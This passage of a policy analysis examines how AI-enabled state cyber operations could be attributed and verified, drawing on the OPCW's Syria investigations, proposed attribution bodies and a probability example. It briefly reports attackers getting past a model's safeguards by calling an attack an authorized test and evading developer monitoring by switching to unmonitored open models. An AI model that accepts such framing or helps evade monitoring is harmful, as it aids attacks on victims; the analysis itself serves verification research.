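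The 2015 meetings could in principle have shortened the delay, because a government can complain in private on weaker evidence than it would need in public. A chapter in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar arrangement, modelled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies reviewed dangerous encounters at sea every year. Officials could then distinguish a captain's recklessness from deliberate policy before anyone raised the matter publicly. This works best when the accused government would rather correct the conduct than defend it. A government has less reason to correct the theft of trade secrets than dangerous conduct at sea, because the stolen secrets are valuable to it, while its navy gains little from a collision.

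The consequences of the 2018 accusations are hard to separate from the wider trade dispute. The United States had imposed tariffs in July 2018 after an investigation whose complaints included cyber theft, so China was already being penalized partly for hacking before the APT10 indictment. The European Union acted later, imposing its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, nearly five years after the pledge. The targets included Zhang, another Chinese man and Huaying Haitai.

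## Attribution by an international body: chemical weapons and proposals for cyberspace

Almost every accusation against China or Russia so far has come from an American company, the US government or one of its allies, so Beijing and Moscow could dismiss it as the work of a rival. A finding from an international body might be harder to dismiss. States tried this after chemical attacks in Syria, where two successive international teams examined the evidence and identified those responsible.

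### The joint mechanism and the veto

In 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. It gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons for destruction, but chemical attacks continued, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent a fact-finding mission. The mission could say whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it.

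In August 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to fill this gap with a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. Over the next two years the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four incidents and the Islamic State group for two.

The last of the six was the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which reportedly killed around 100 people. On 26 October 2017, the mechanism blamed Syria for the attack. Two days earlier, Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate. Russia vetoed two more proposals in November, and the mechanism closed.

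### The vote of June 2018

No state has a veto in the conference of the OPCW's members, so Britain and its allies took the matter there. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the members that the OPCW could assign responsibility without changing the Convention, as Shany and Schmitt (2020) recount in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and to allow the director-general to help any other member investigating an attack on its own territory.

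The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. By then, the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used, or likely used, in 39 incidents. The team left out the six incidents that the joint mechanism had settled, and began with three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

### How the team reached its finding

In its first report, published on 8 April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for all three attacks. OPCW (2020) gives the approximate time of each attack, the type of aircraft and the base it came from. Two Su-22 jets from Shayrat airbase each dropped a sarin bomb, one on 24 March and the other on 30 March. On 25 March, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital. The attacks affected at least 106 people.

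The team couldn't visit Ltamenah because Syria refused to deal with it. It interviewed 20 people, obtained videos and satellite images, and had laboratories analyze samples and specialists examine munition remains. It also used the joint mechanism's archives and received information or other help from 16 member states. It had no power to make anyone hand over documents or answer questions.

The investigators tested four explanations:

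1. Someone brought the chemicals to the site and used them there.
2. An aircraft dropped them.
3. Someone launched or spread them in another way.
4. There was only a conventional attack, and someone added chemicals afterwards to blame the other side.

The fourth explanation is a false flag, which Syria had repeatedly alleged. People gave the team the names of supposed organizers, but it found nothing connecting them to these three attacks. The team concluded that the only reasonable explanation of the evidence as a whole was that the air force was responsible.

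The team stated its conclusions on "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for international fact-finding. This standard requires enough reliable information, consistent with the other evidence, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that a particular person or group was involved. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similar test when they issue an arrest warrant, but need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Although the standard doesn't correspond to any percentage, readers can learn from it what the evidence has to establish, which they can't learn from a company's statement of "high confidence".

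The team could not establish who had given the orders, though it thought only the highest levels of the armed forces could have done so. This gap hardly matters for state responsibility, because an air force is an organ of the state and Syria is responsible for its crews' actions even if they exceed their orders. By identifying the aircraft, the investigators therefore also established the link to the government. Identifying a hacking tool does not establish such a link, because a contractor or a student can use the same tool as an intelligence service.

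### What Russia and Syria objected to

Russia rejected the report the next day. Its Ministry for Foreign Affairs called the team the product of "political and legal manipulations by Western countries" (*Comment by the Information and Press Department*, 2020). Russia had argued since 2018 that only the Security Council could assign responsibility. Supporters of the team could point to the Convention's rules, which require investigators to report anything that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon. The rules mention the weapon's origin but not who used it, so Russia had an arguable point. However, the Security Council could not have assigned responsibility while Russia was willing to use its veto.

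Another official objection, circulated by the United Nations (2020), was that the standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", showed that the investigators had been unable to reach a clear conclusion. However, the OPCW had told its members in June 2019 what degree of certainty the team would use, nine months before the team had any findings. Firmer wording would probably not have helped, because Russia also didn't accept the joint mechanism's earlier statement that it "is confident" of Syria's responsibility for Khan Shaykhun, as quoted in The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*.

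The objectors also argued that Syria's forces had no military need for chemical weapons around Ltamenah. This is weak evidence of innocence, because armies do things that outsiders consider unnecessary, and the argument doesn't explain the bomb fragments or the hole in the hospital roof.

Syria denied ever using chemical weapons and said that armed groups had invented incidents to turn world opinion against it. The investigators tested this explanation, offered to meet Syrian officials at a place of the officials' choosing, and decided not to treat Syria's refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt. Their lack of access weakened the evidence, because they could not take fresh samples and other people had collected some of the material before the OPCW took charge of it. The team did check how each item had reached it. Syria had limited grounds to object to this weakness, since it had kept the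 investigators out.

The investigators' findings also count against the charge of bias. The joint mechanism had blamed Islamic State twice, and in 2024 the OPCW team blamed the group for another attack, in the town of Marea.

### What the finding changed

The team could establish facts, but only the OPCW's member states could declare Syria in breach of the Convention. On the day the report was published, OPCW director-general Fernando Arias said the next steps were up to the organization, the UN Secretary-General and others, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog* (2020). A week later the Secretary-General sent the report to the Security Council, where Russia still had a veto.

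The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria didn't comply. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to a member. China and Russia voted against the suspension. The penalty was mild for sarin attacks, and President Bashar al-Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

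The international finding therefore helped persuade a large majority of states, but it did not persuade Syria's main ally or lead to a severe punishment. It's hard to say how many of the 87 would have voted the same way on American intelligence alone, and many of them had already supported creating the team.

The poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 raises the same question. Britain identified a Russian nerve agent and then asked the OPCW to check. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had used it. Shany and Schmitt argue that Britain wanted the added credibility, since it plainly had the technical ability. But about 20 of Britain's partners had started to expel Russian diplomats more than two weeks before the OPCW published its summary, so close allies apparently didn't need an independent finding. Such a finding probably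 matters more to governments that trust neither side.

### Three designs for cyberspace

Proposals for a similar body in cyberspace go back at least to 2014, when the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states. Microsoft proposed a mixed body of governments and companies in 2016. In *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) designed a body without governments. Shany and Schmitt, both professors of international law, left most of the design open. In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) prefer common standards of evidence to a new institution. The table compares the last three proposals with the chemical weapons team.

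| Design | Who sits on it | Who supplies the evidence | Whether findings bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW team | Staff of an organization of states | Member states, witnesses, laboratories, public sources | No; member states decide what follows |
| Davis and colleagues | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research groups; no states | The victim; others may volunteer data | No; the body publishes them and recommends no penalty |
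| Shany and Schmitt | A multinational group, public, private or mixed | Ideally governments and security firms; terms left open | No binding force proposed; others could base sanctions on them |
| Siebens and Pytlak | No new body; governments still decide | Governments, with technical help from companies | No, unless a court rules on the evidence |

Davis and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Only the victim of an attack could ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose which requests to accept. A small team would examine the victim's systems under a confidentiality agreement. Members would analyze the evidence separately before trying to reach a consensus, and would record majority and minority opinions if they could not agree. Affected parties could respond before publication.

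The RAND researchers excluded states from the consortium because governments rely on evidence they won't publish, accuse others for political purposes, and would steer it away from cases that might expose their own operations. John Davis, the lead author, also told CyberScoop that the politics of including them would be too difficult (*International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*). Supportive governments could still volunteer information. If the experts couldn't reach a conclusion without secret intelligence, they would say so.

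That limit would affect the cases that matter most here, because a red line on what states do requires showing that a state commanded the attack. The RAND researchers expect this to be even harder than naming the individuals behind it. Choosing the members would also be harder today than it looked in 2017. The study's examples of possible participants include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, China's Huawei and Russia's Kaspersky, but the United States has since restricted trade with Huawei and banned sales of Kaspersky's software.

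Shany and Schmitt concluded from workshops with officials and experts that the strongest cyber powers had little interest in an international attribution body. These states can investigate attacks themselves or with allies, and they can punish the attacker without outside help. Some also prefer the law to be vague, because clear rules might restrain them more than their adversaries. Shany and Schmitt therefore expect interest to come from other states and the European Union. Weaker states lack their own investigators, states that want to accuse jointly need evidence they can all trust, and the EU needs a basis for sanctions that will survive a challenge in court.

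This is a sensible group for the body to serve, but it leaves out the United States and China, the two governments that an AI red line would most need to satisfy. A finding requested by Estonia might persuade Brazil, but it would not oblige the United States to show its evidence or China to accept the result.

Siebens and Pytlak think that states are unlikely to create an independent body. They want governments to agree on how much evidence an accusation needs and how openly to present it. Governments would also name the rule they accuse a state of breaking. They could adopt these standards piece by piece, starting with allies. But shared standards don't provide a neutral judge, and a government could claim to have met them with evidence that it won't let anyone else see.

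Progress has been slow. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) reports that diplomats and company experts at a Geneva workshop in May 2026 were still discussing whether common standards were feasible or useful. The speakers were also unsure whether public accusations change behavior, and thought any such effect might be "waning".

Microsoft paid for both the RAND and the Stimson studies, and governments had been suspicious of its motives when it made its own proposal. But some of the same ideas appear in Shany and Schmitt's work, which the Dutch foreign ministry and an Israeli university center funded.

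### What Washington and Beijing say about evidence

The United States and China have both accepted that accusations against states "should be substantiated". A UN expert group that included every permanent member of the Security Council used that wording in 2015, and all UN members endorsed the group's norms in 2021. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* calls the norms politically binding as a result, but they create no legal duty. They also don't specify how much evidence is enough or who has to see it.

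The American and British governments hold that a state may accuse another without publishing its evidence. China usually responds to accusations by demanding evidence, as it did over GTG-1002. The American and Chinese positions suit their governments, because the United States has more secret sources to protect and China has been accused more often.

Levite and colleagues brought American and Chinese scholars together to address this dispute in 2022. None of them spoke for a government, but Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, titled a chapter with the Chinese complaint that public attribution is "ill-substantiated". Chen Dongxiao, the president of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, wrote in a foreword that the two countries disagree about how the dispute began, who should be held responsible for cyberattacks and how to settle such cases.

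The American side also criticized its own government. Scott Collard, a US Navy officer, wrote that American accusations vary in timing, in wording and in which office makes them, so they can look politically motivated. American companies sometimes add to the confusion by naming a country before speaking to their government. Collard recommended private talks modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, but conceded that even these require considerable trust, because states often withhold evidence that would reveal secret capabilities.

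### China's accusations against American agencies

China has also begun to accuse others in public. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said that the intruders worked American office hours and stopped for American holidays, and that many of their tools matched NSA software that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked from 2016 onward.

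Working hours and holidays are as weak as evidence here as they were in Anthropic's case against GTG-1002. The matching tools are stronger evidence, but only for attacks before the leak, because anyone could use them afterwards. North Korean hackers, for example, built a leaked NSA exploit into the 2017 WannaCry attack.

In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks around the Asian Winter Games. The police published the names but explained little about how they had identified the three. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the center that keeps the country's standard time, and a government response team published a technical analysis that listed 42 tools. Anthropic published much less than this to support its claim that GTG-1002 was Chinese.

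None of this proves the Chinese accusations, which also come from a rival government and its companies. The United States can dismiss them for the same reasons China gives for dismissing American accusations. A body that applied the same standard to the Xi'an case and GTG-1002 would gain credibility with third countries, whatever it found. But China and the United States would each have to let the body examine an operation they may well have carried out.

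### What an AI case would need

Because Syria had declared its chemical weapons stockpile, chemists knew the impurities in its sarin ingredients and could compare samples from an attack with them. The joint mechanism used this comparison to connect the Khan Shaykhun attack with Syrian production. In an AI case, the most useful evidence would be the account records, but a private company holds them and may have good reasons not to show them to anyone, especially a body with Chinese or Russian members.

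The RAND design relies on a victim who asks for help and opens its own systems, so it doesn't quite fit cases like GTG-1002. There, Anthropic found the attacks and held the most informative records, while the victims remained anonymous. An AI company would need to be able to bring a case itself, with the victims' consent where its records contain their stolen files.

The records would also have to survive until investigators could read them. The OPCW team started work more than two years after the Ltamenah attacks, and an AI company might delete its logs in that time. The company could make a sealed copy on the day it discovered the misuse and give investigators the copy's hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing even one character would change the hash, so investigators could check that nobody had edited the copy since. They could not tell from the hash whether the copy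 was complete or accurate to begin with.

The victim could provide a further check without anyone reading a prompt. Suppose its logs show the exact times of 20 commands the intruder ran. The victim gives these times to the investigators, who mix them with 180 invented ones and send all 200 to the AI company. The company marks the times at which the suspect accounts issued a matching instruction. If it marks the 20 real times and no others, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the accounts almost certainly took part in the attack. The test works only if the victim hasn't already told the company the times, so the two would have to hold back some details when they first spoke. The test also wouldn't show who was using the accounts.

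To learn more about the operators, investigators would have to read prompts, which could expose people who had done nothing wrong. Attackers may use stolen keys or go through middlemen, so the records of an attack may include the work of innocent companies. The AI company could remove unrelated requests and replace names with codes. The investigators would ask for a real name only when it affected their conclusion, and in many countries they would need a court order to get it.

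Companies also fear that an outsider will learn how they detect misuse, but for most questions investigators wouldn't need to know. A prompt that contains the address of an attacker's server is evidence however the company found it. It is harder to make sure the company hasn't been selective, because it decides which accounts belong to the operation and could leave out those that suggest a different culprit. To check this, investigators could bring their own list of servers and file signatures and watch while staff searched all the company's records for them. The investigators would see any matches without learning how the company detects misuse.

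OpenAI showed that some access is possible when it let METR and Redwood read its transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. But a hostile government would not accept OpenAI's right to delete passages from the two groups' report. An expert chosen by both sides could review each deleted passage and rule on whether the company had good reason to remove it. Investigators from third countries could read the transcripts, so that neither Chinese nor American officials saw the records of the other country's companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

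Companies might still refuse, and neither the OPCW team nor the RAND consortium could have forced them. A treaty could require each government to make its own companies preserve such records and give investigators access to them. China would have to accept this for its companies too. In return, outsiders could test accusations that it calls baseless. Neither government has offered anything like this.

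Even complete access to the records would usually not reveal the operators' connection to a state. In Syria, investigators could make that connection through the aircraft, and member states gave them other information. In an AI case, investigators would have to ask governments for intelligence, and a government that won't publish an intercepted message would hesitate to show it to an international staff.

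## How the cases compare, and what a report or its absence shows

In most of the AI cases, outsiders have better evidence of what happened than of which state, if any, was responsible. The first table grades the published evidence for the five links in an accusation of breach. The grades are rough judgments, and an accuser may hold better evidence in private. Because governments haven't agreed on a ban, the last column uses the proposed red lines. The last row covers a new case from July 2026, in which hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems.

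| Case | The act happened | The AI's part | Who ran it | Acted for a state | Crosses a proposed red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak | Probably not |
| GTG-20006 (hotel Wi-Fi) | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Probably not |
| GTG-10007 (Hunan students) | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Probably not |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | No |
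| Radio Lengo Songo | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | No |
| LKM Company | Strong | Strong | Strong | None | No |
| Distillation | Moderate | Models copied, not used to attack | Moderate | Weak | No |
| Hugging Face attack | Strong | Strong | Strong | No state involved | Close |
| Attack on Taiwan | Strong | Moderate | None | Weak | Unclear |

The second table shows what the accusers published, who confirmed it and how the accused state replied. A dash means the accounts of the case mention no confirmation or no reply.

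| Case | Evidence published | Independent confirmation | Accused state's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Phases of the attack; reasons for blaming China only later, in outline | No victim or government in public | China denied it |
| GTG-20006 | Indicators, malware names, one online handle | Microsoft, after the companies had been in touch | – |
| GTG-10007 | Operators' background and working methods | – | – |
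| Campaign against Takaichi | Plan, status reports, matching posts | Anyone can check the posts | China saw no basis for it |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Staff contracts, contacts with state media | Two outside groups confirmed the people | – |
| LKM Company | Sites, fake accounts, shared hosting | – | No state accused |
| Distillation | Dates and source models; Anthropic's counts | Agencies and Anthropic agree in part | China denied it and threatened countermeasures |
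| Hugging Face attack | Two long reports, based on transcripts and logs | The victim and two outside groups | No state accused |
| Attack on Taiwan | Analysis of the hackers' own files | Taiwan confirmed the attack, not its origin | No immediate reply from China |

Account records usually show what the AI did but seldom who employed the user. In all three cases with moderate evidence of a state's involvement, some of that evidence came from sources other than account records: two governments' earlier attribution of Midnight Blizzard, older research on Spamouflage, and outside investigators who follow Wagner.

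The Hugging Face attack is the best confirmed case. Nobody accused a state, and the developer had a reason to cooperate with the victim. There is little confirmation for GTG-1002 or for the claim that Beijing knew about distillation, both of which involve accusations against a government.

China rejected all three accusations that it answered, although the accusers had published very different amounts of evidence.

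No case has good evidence for all five links. The one that came closest to a proposed red line was an accident.

### What a report or a silent year is worth

A report describes one operation, but a party to a treaty wants to know whether the other side is complying. Suppose two states, Arland and Besk, have banned a certain kind of AI operation, and Besk is trying to work out whether Arland is cheating. The states and all the numbers that follow are invented.

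If Arland cheats, it runs ten forbidden operations a year. It uses a monitored model, one whose developer watches for misuse, for 30 percent of them. The developer detects half of those operations, attributes half of the detected ones to Arland, and publishes reports on 80 percent of those it attributes. Each operation therefore has a 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 6 percent, chance of leading to a public report. The chance that none of the ten is reported is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 54 percent, so Besk has about a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one report in a year when Arland cheats.

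If Arland complies, somebody still falsely accuses it in 5 percent of years. Besk begins by thinking cheating and compliance equally likely.

If there were 200 states like Arland and half were cheating, reports would appear in one year about 46 of the cheats and 5 of the others. Cheats would make up 46 of the 51 accused states, so a report raises the probability of cheating from 50 to about 90 percent. Of the 149 states with no report, 54 would be cheating, so a year without a report lowers the probability only to about 36 percent.

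Besk could learn more from silence if Arland depended on monitored models. If Arland used them for 90 percent of its operations, each operation would have an 18 percent chance of leading to a report, and only about 14 of the 100 cheats would go a year without one. Silence would then lower the probability of cheating to about 13 percent.

The table shows the effect of changing one number while the rest stay the same. For simplicity, it leaves out false accusations against a state that is cheating anyway.

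| Change to the example | Chance of a report if Arland cheats | Probability of cheating after a report | Probability of cheating after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 90% | 36% |
| 90% of operations use monitored models | 86% | 95% | 13% |
| 5% of operations use monitored models | 10% | 66% | 49% |
| False accusations in 20% of years | 46% | 70% | 40% |
| Besk starts at 10% instead of 50% | 46% | 51% | 6% |

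### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the ten operations as independent, but a real intelligence service probably chooses its tools once and uses them for everything. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Arland runs all ten operations on monitored models and a 70 percent chance that it runs none on them. The average number of operations on monitored models is the same as before, but the chance of at least one report falls from 46 to 27 percent, and a year without a report lowers the probability of cheating only to 44 percent.

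The difference grows over time. If the operations are independent, three years without a report would bring the probability down to about 15 percent. But if Arland's service has moved entirely to models that nobody monitors, Besk will learn almost nothing from even ten years without a report.

The example also assumes that Besk knows how often accusers are wrong, but nobody has measured this. Measuring it would require many cases in which the truth was established independently of the accusation, and few accusations of state hacking reach a court. The 5 percent also has to cover all accusers together. If five companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of falsely accusing Arland in a given year, Arland would be falsely accused in about 23 percent of years.

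False accusations may also become more common. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI agents could come to use similar techniques, which would make it harder to tell groups apart. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives some support for this. The least skilled attackers in its data used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. A treaty would also give third parties a reason to frame Arland, perhaps with stolen keys.

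Besk also has to decide what counts as a report. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) matched ChatGPT accounts to groups that two security firms were already tracking. The match is fairly definite, since at least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. But an account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign had shared images with an earlier Chinese operation, and OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". If Besk counts such hints as reports, it will catch more cheating and make more false accusations.

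### Models that nobody watches

Arland decides how many of its operations use a monitored model. Once a report carries a penalty, it has a reason to use none.

The alternatives already exist. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that developers have little insight into open models that users run on their own hardware, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall these models after release. A state can also build a model for its own agencies and never release it.

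The attack on Taiwan shows that investigators can learn an operation's scale and targets without a developer's records. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that over four days in July, a system of up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. It also targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The Israeli firm Dream found the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

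The archive showed that the hackers had built their system from two freely available agent programs and got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorized test. But Lee (2026) notes in *Dark models* that Dream could not determine which model they used. CyberScoop refers to open-source models, though free agent programs can also run on a commercial one.

The files contained simplified Chinese, which people write in mainland China but also in Singapore and Malaysia. Neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attack came from. Ynetnews reports that the Taiwanese ministry's statement did not mention China, even though Taiwan regularly accuses Beijing of hacking. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, adds that Dream was the only firm to have published an analysis of the archive. Finding such an archive also takes luck, so it would be hard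 for a treaty to rely on such finds.

Other security firms have found hackers with ties to the Chinese state using open models. In Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 says such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI and using it to develop malware. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model but said DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and are easy to adapt. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites CrowdStrike as saying in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. These hackers may never have used Claude or ChatGPT, so their choice of DeepSeek doesn't prove that they were avoiding detection.

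The campaign against Takaichi is better evidence of switching models, because it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. According to CyberScoop, the group likely used another model to prepare it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described a growing number of users who combined several models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other video models.

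A state that moves only part of its work off an American company's service may still get caught, because the rest leaves account records, as the Takaichi status reports did. But it would presumably move the forbidden part first, leaving the company with records of translation and editing.

Hackers lose less capability by switching from closed to open models than they used to. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes the gap between the two on cyber tasks as "real but narrowing". According to Lawfare, an attacker with little apparent skill who relied on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate just as much with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine.

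Chinese developers have started to withhold some AI capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba did not release its newest Qwen model for download. China's Ministry of Commerce has also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

These steps could hinder foreign hackers. They do little for verification, because an export ban doesn't stop China's own agencies from using the tools at home, and older models remain in circulation. If hackers have to use a Chinese company's online service instead, that company will hold account records, but Lee says the makers of Chinese models don't report misuse.

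Recognizing a Chinese model would not identify the user either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

### How many cases never become reports

Even for monitored models, the public doesn't know what share of operations ends in a report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the total number of bans was higher. The data are anonymized, and the paper doesn't give the number of accounts that belonged to state-linked groups.

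OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes scams, and the company did not say how many networks it disrupted without reporting them. Readers therefore cannot calculate from either company's figures how often detection leads to attribution, or how often attribution leads to publication. The 50 and 80 percent in the example could be much too high or much too low.

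The accounts that companies catch may not be typical. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), thinks Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may deliberately avoid its models.

Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, but they concede that better detection may have contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such sources rarely support a confident claim that AI caused a trend. Similarly, reports about Arland might increase in a given year because Arland cheated more or because a company had hired more investigators.

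The absence of a report would be more informative if companies published yearly totals of the accounts they banned for hacking and influence operations, the number they matched to a state-linked group, and the number of those matches they made public. These totals would reveal little about how companies detect these operations.

A company can't count misuse it hasn't seen, so the share it misses is harder to establish. It could hire testers to imitate a state's hackers on its service, without warning its investigators, and publish how many the investigators caught. The result would be better than a guess, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the testers imitated the state's hackers.

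### Mostly American accusers

American companies produced most of the reports in the tables, and being based in the US affects what they find. Anthropic doesn't sell to users in China, so a hacker there breaks its rules just by signing up, while an American contractor who sends similar prompts may look like any other customer.

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations, which originated in Russia and elsewhere in Europe, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia and Africa. It lists none from the United States. Outsiders can't tell whether American agencies didn't use Claude for such work, or whether they did and Anthropic missed it or chose not to publish it.

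These reports could all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture. Suppose the companies reporting on Arland and Besk are all in Besk, and they publish 80 percent of the operations they attribute to Arland but only 8 percent of those they attribute to their own government. With the other numbers unchanged, a year without reports would be some evidence that Arland had complied, but it would leave a neutral observer's estimate for Besk almost exactly where it started, at 50 percent.

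China also accuses others, but mostly through its ministries and police. *DPP group found behind cyberattack* (Cao, 2025) reports that in May 2025 police in Guangzhou attributed a cyberattack on a technology company to hackers affiliated with Taiwan's governing party. Reports by DeepSeek or Alibaba on foreign governments' misuse of their models would be closer counterparts to the American ones.

### Timely detection and shared evidence

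Arms control has older standards for this kind of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to ensure "timely detection" if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material. Its traditional goal is to detect diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within up to a year for material that needs much more processing. These periods roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, set a similar standard in 1988 when he defined verification as effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit.

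By this standard, attribution comes too late to stop a single attack. One criminal breach in Anthropic's September report went from first access to bulk theft in hours. Anthropic published its findings on GTG-1002 two months after the first alert, which is quick, but the spies had already taken some data. Other cases take far longer. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that had operated since May 2018, and the US Justice Department seized its platforms only in August 2026.

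Attribution is more likely to come in time when a campaign goes on for years. In the example, each operation has a 6 percent chance of leading to a report, so Arland would run about 17 operations over 20 months, on average, before the first report. The average would fall to about seven months if Arland used monitored models for 90 percent of its operations, and rise to ten years if it used them for 5 percent. Whether 20 months is soon enough depends on what the treaty bans. It could be soon enough for stolen research, which may take years to turn into a product, but not for an attack on a power grid, which does its damage at once.

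Arms control also relies on evidence that both parties have agreed to accept. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their nuclear forces, inspected each other's bases by agreed procedures and took disputes to a joint commission. In the AI cases, the accuser or a company in the accuser's country usually collects the evidence and decides how much of it to show.

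The same report can then leave two readers with very different estimates of the probability of cheating. Besk started at 50 percent, trusted the accusers and ended at 90 percent. An ally of Arland might start at 10 percent and believe that American companies falsely accuse a compliant state in 20 percent of years. One report should raise that ally's estimate to only about 20 percent, and a second year with a report would raise it to 37 percent. If the ally were convinced that the rate of false accusations was really 5 percent, the first report alone would raise its estimate to 51 percent.
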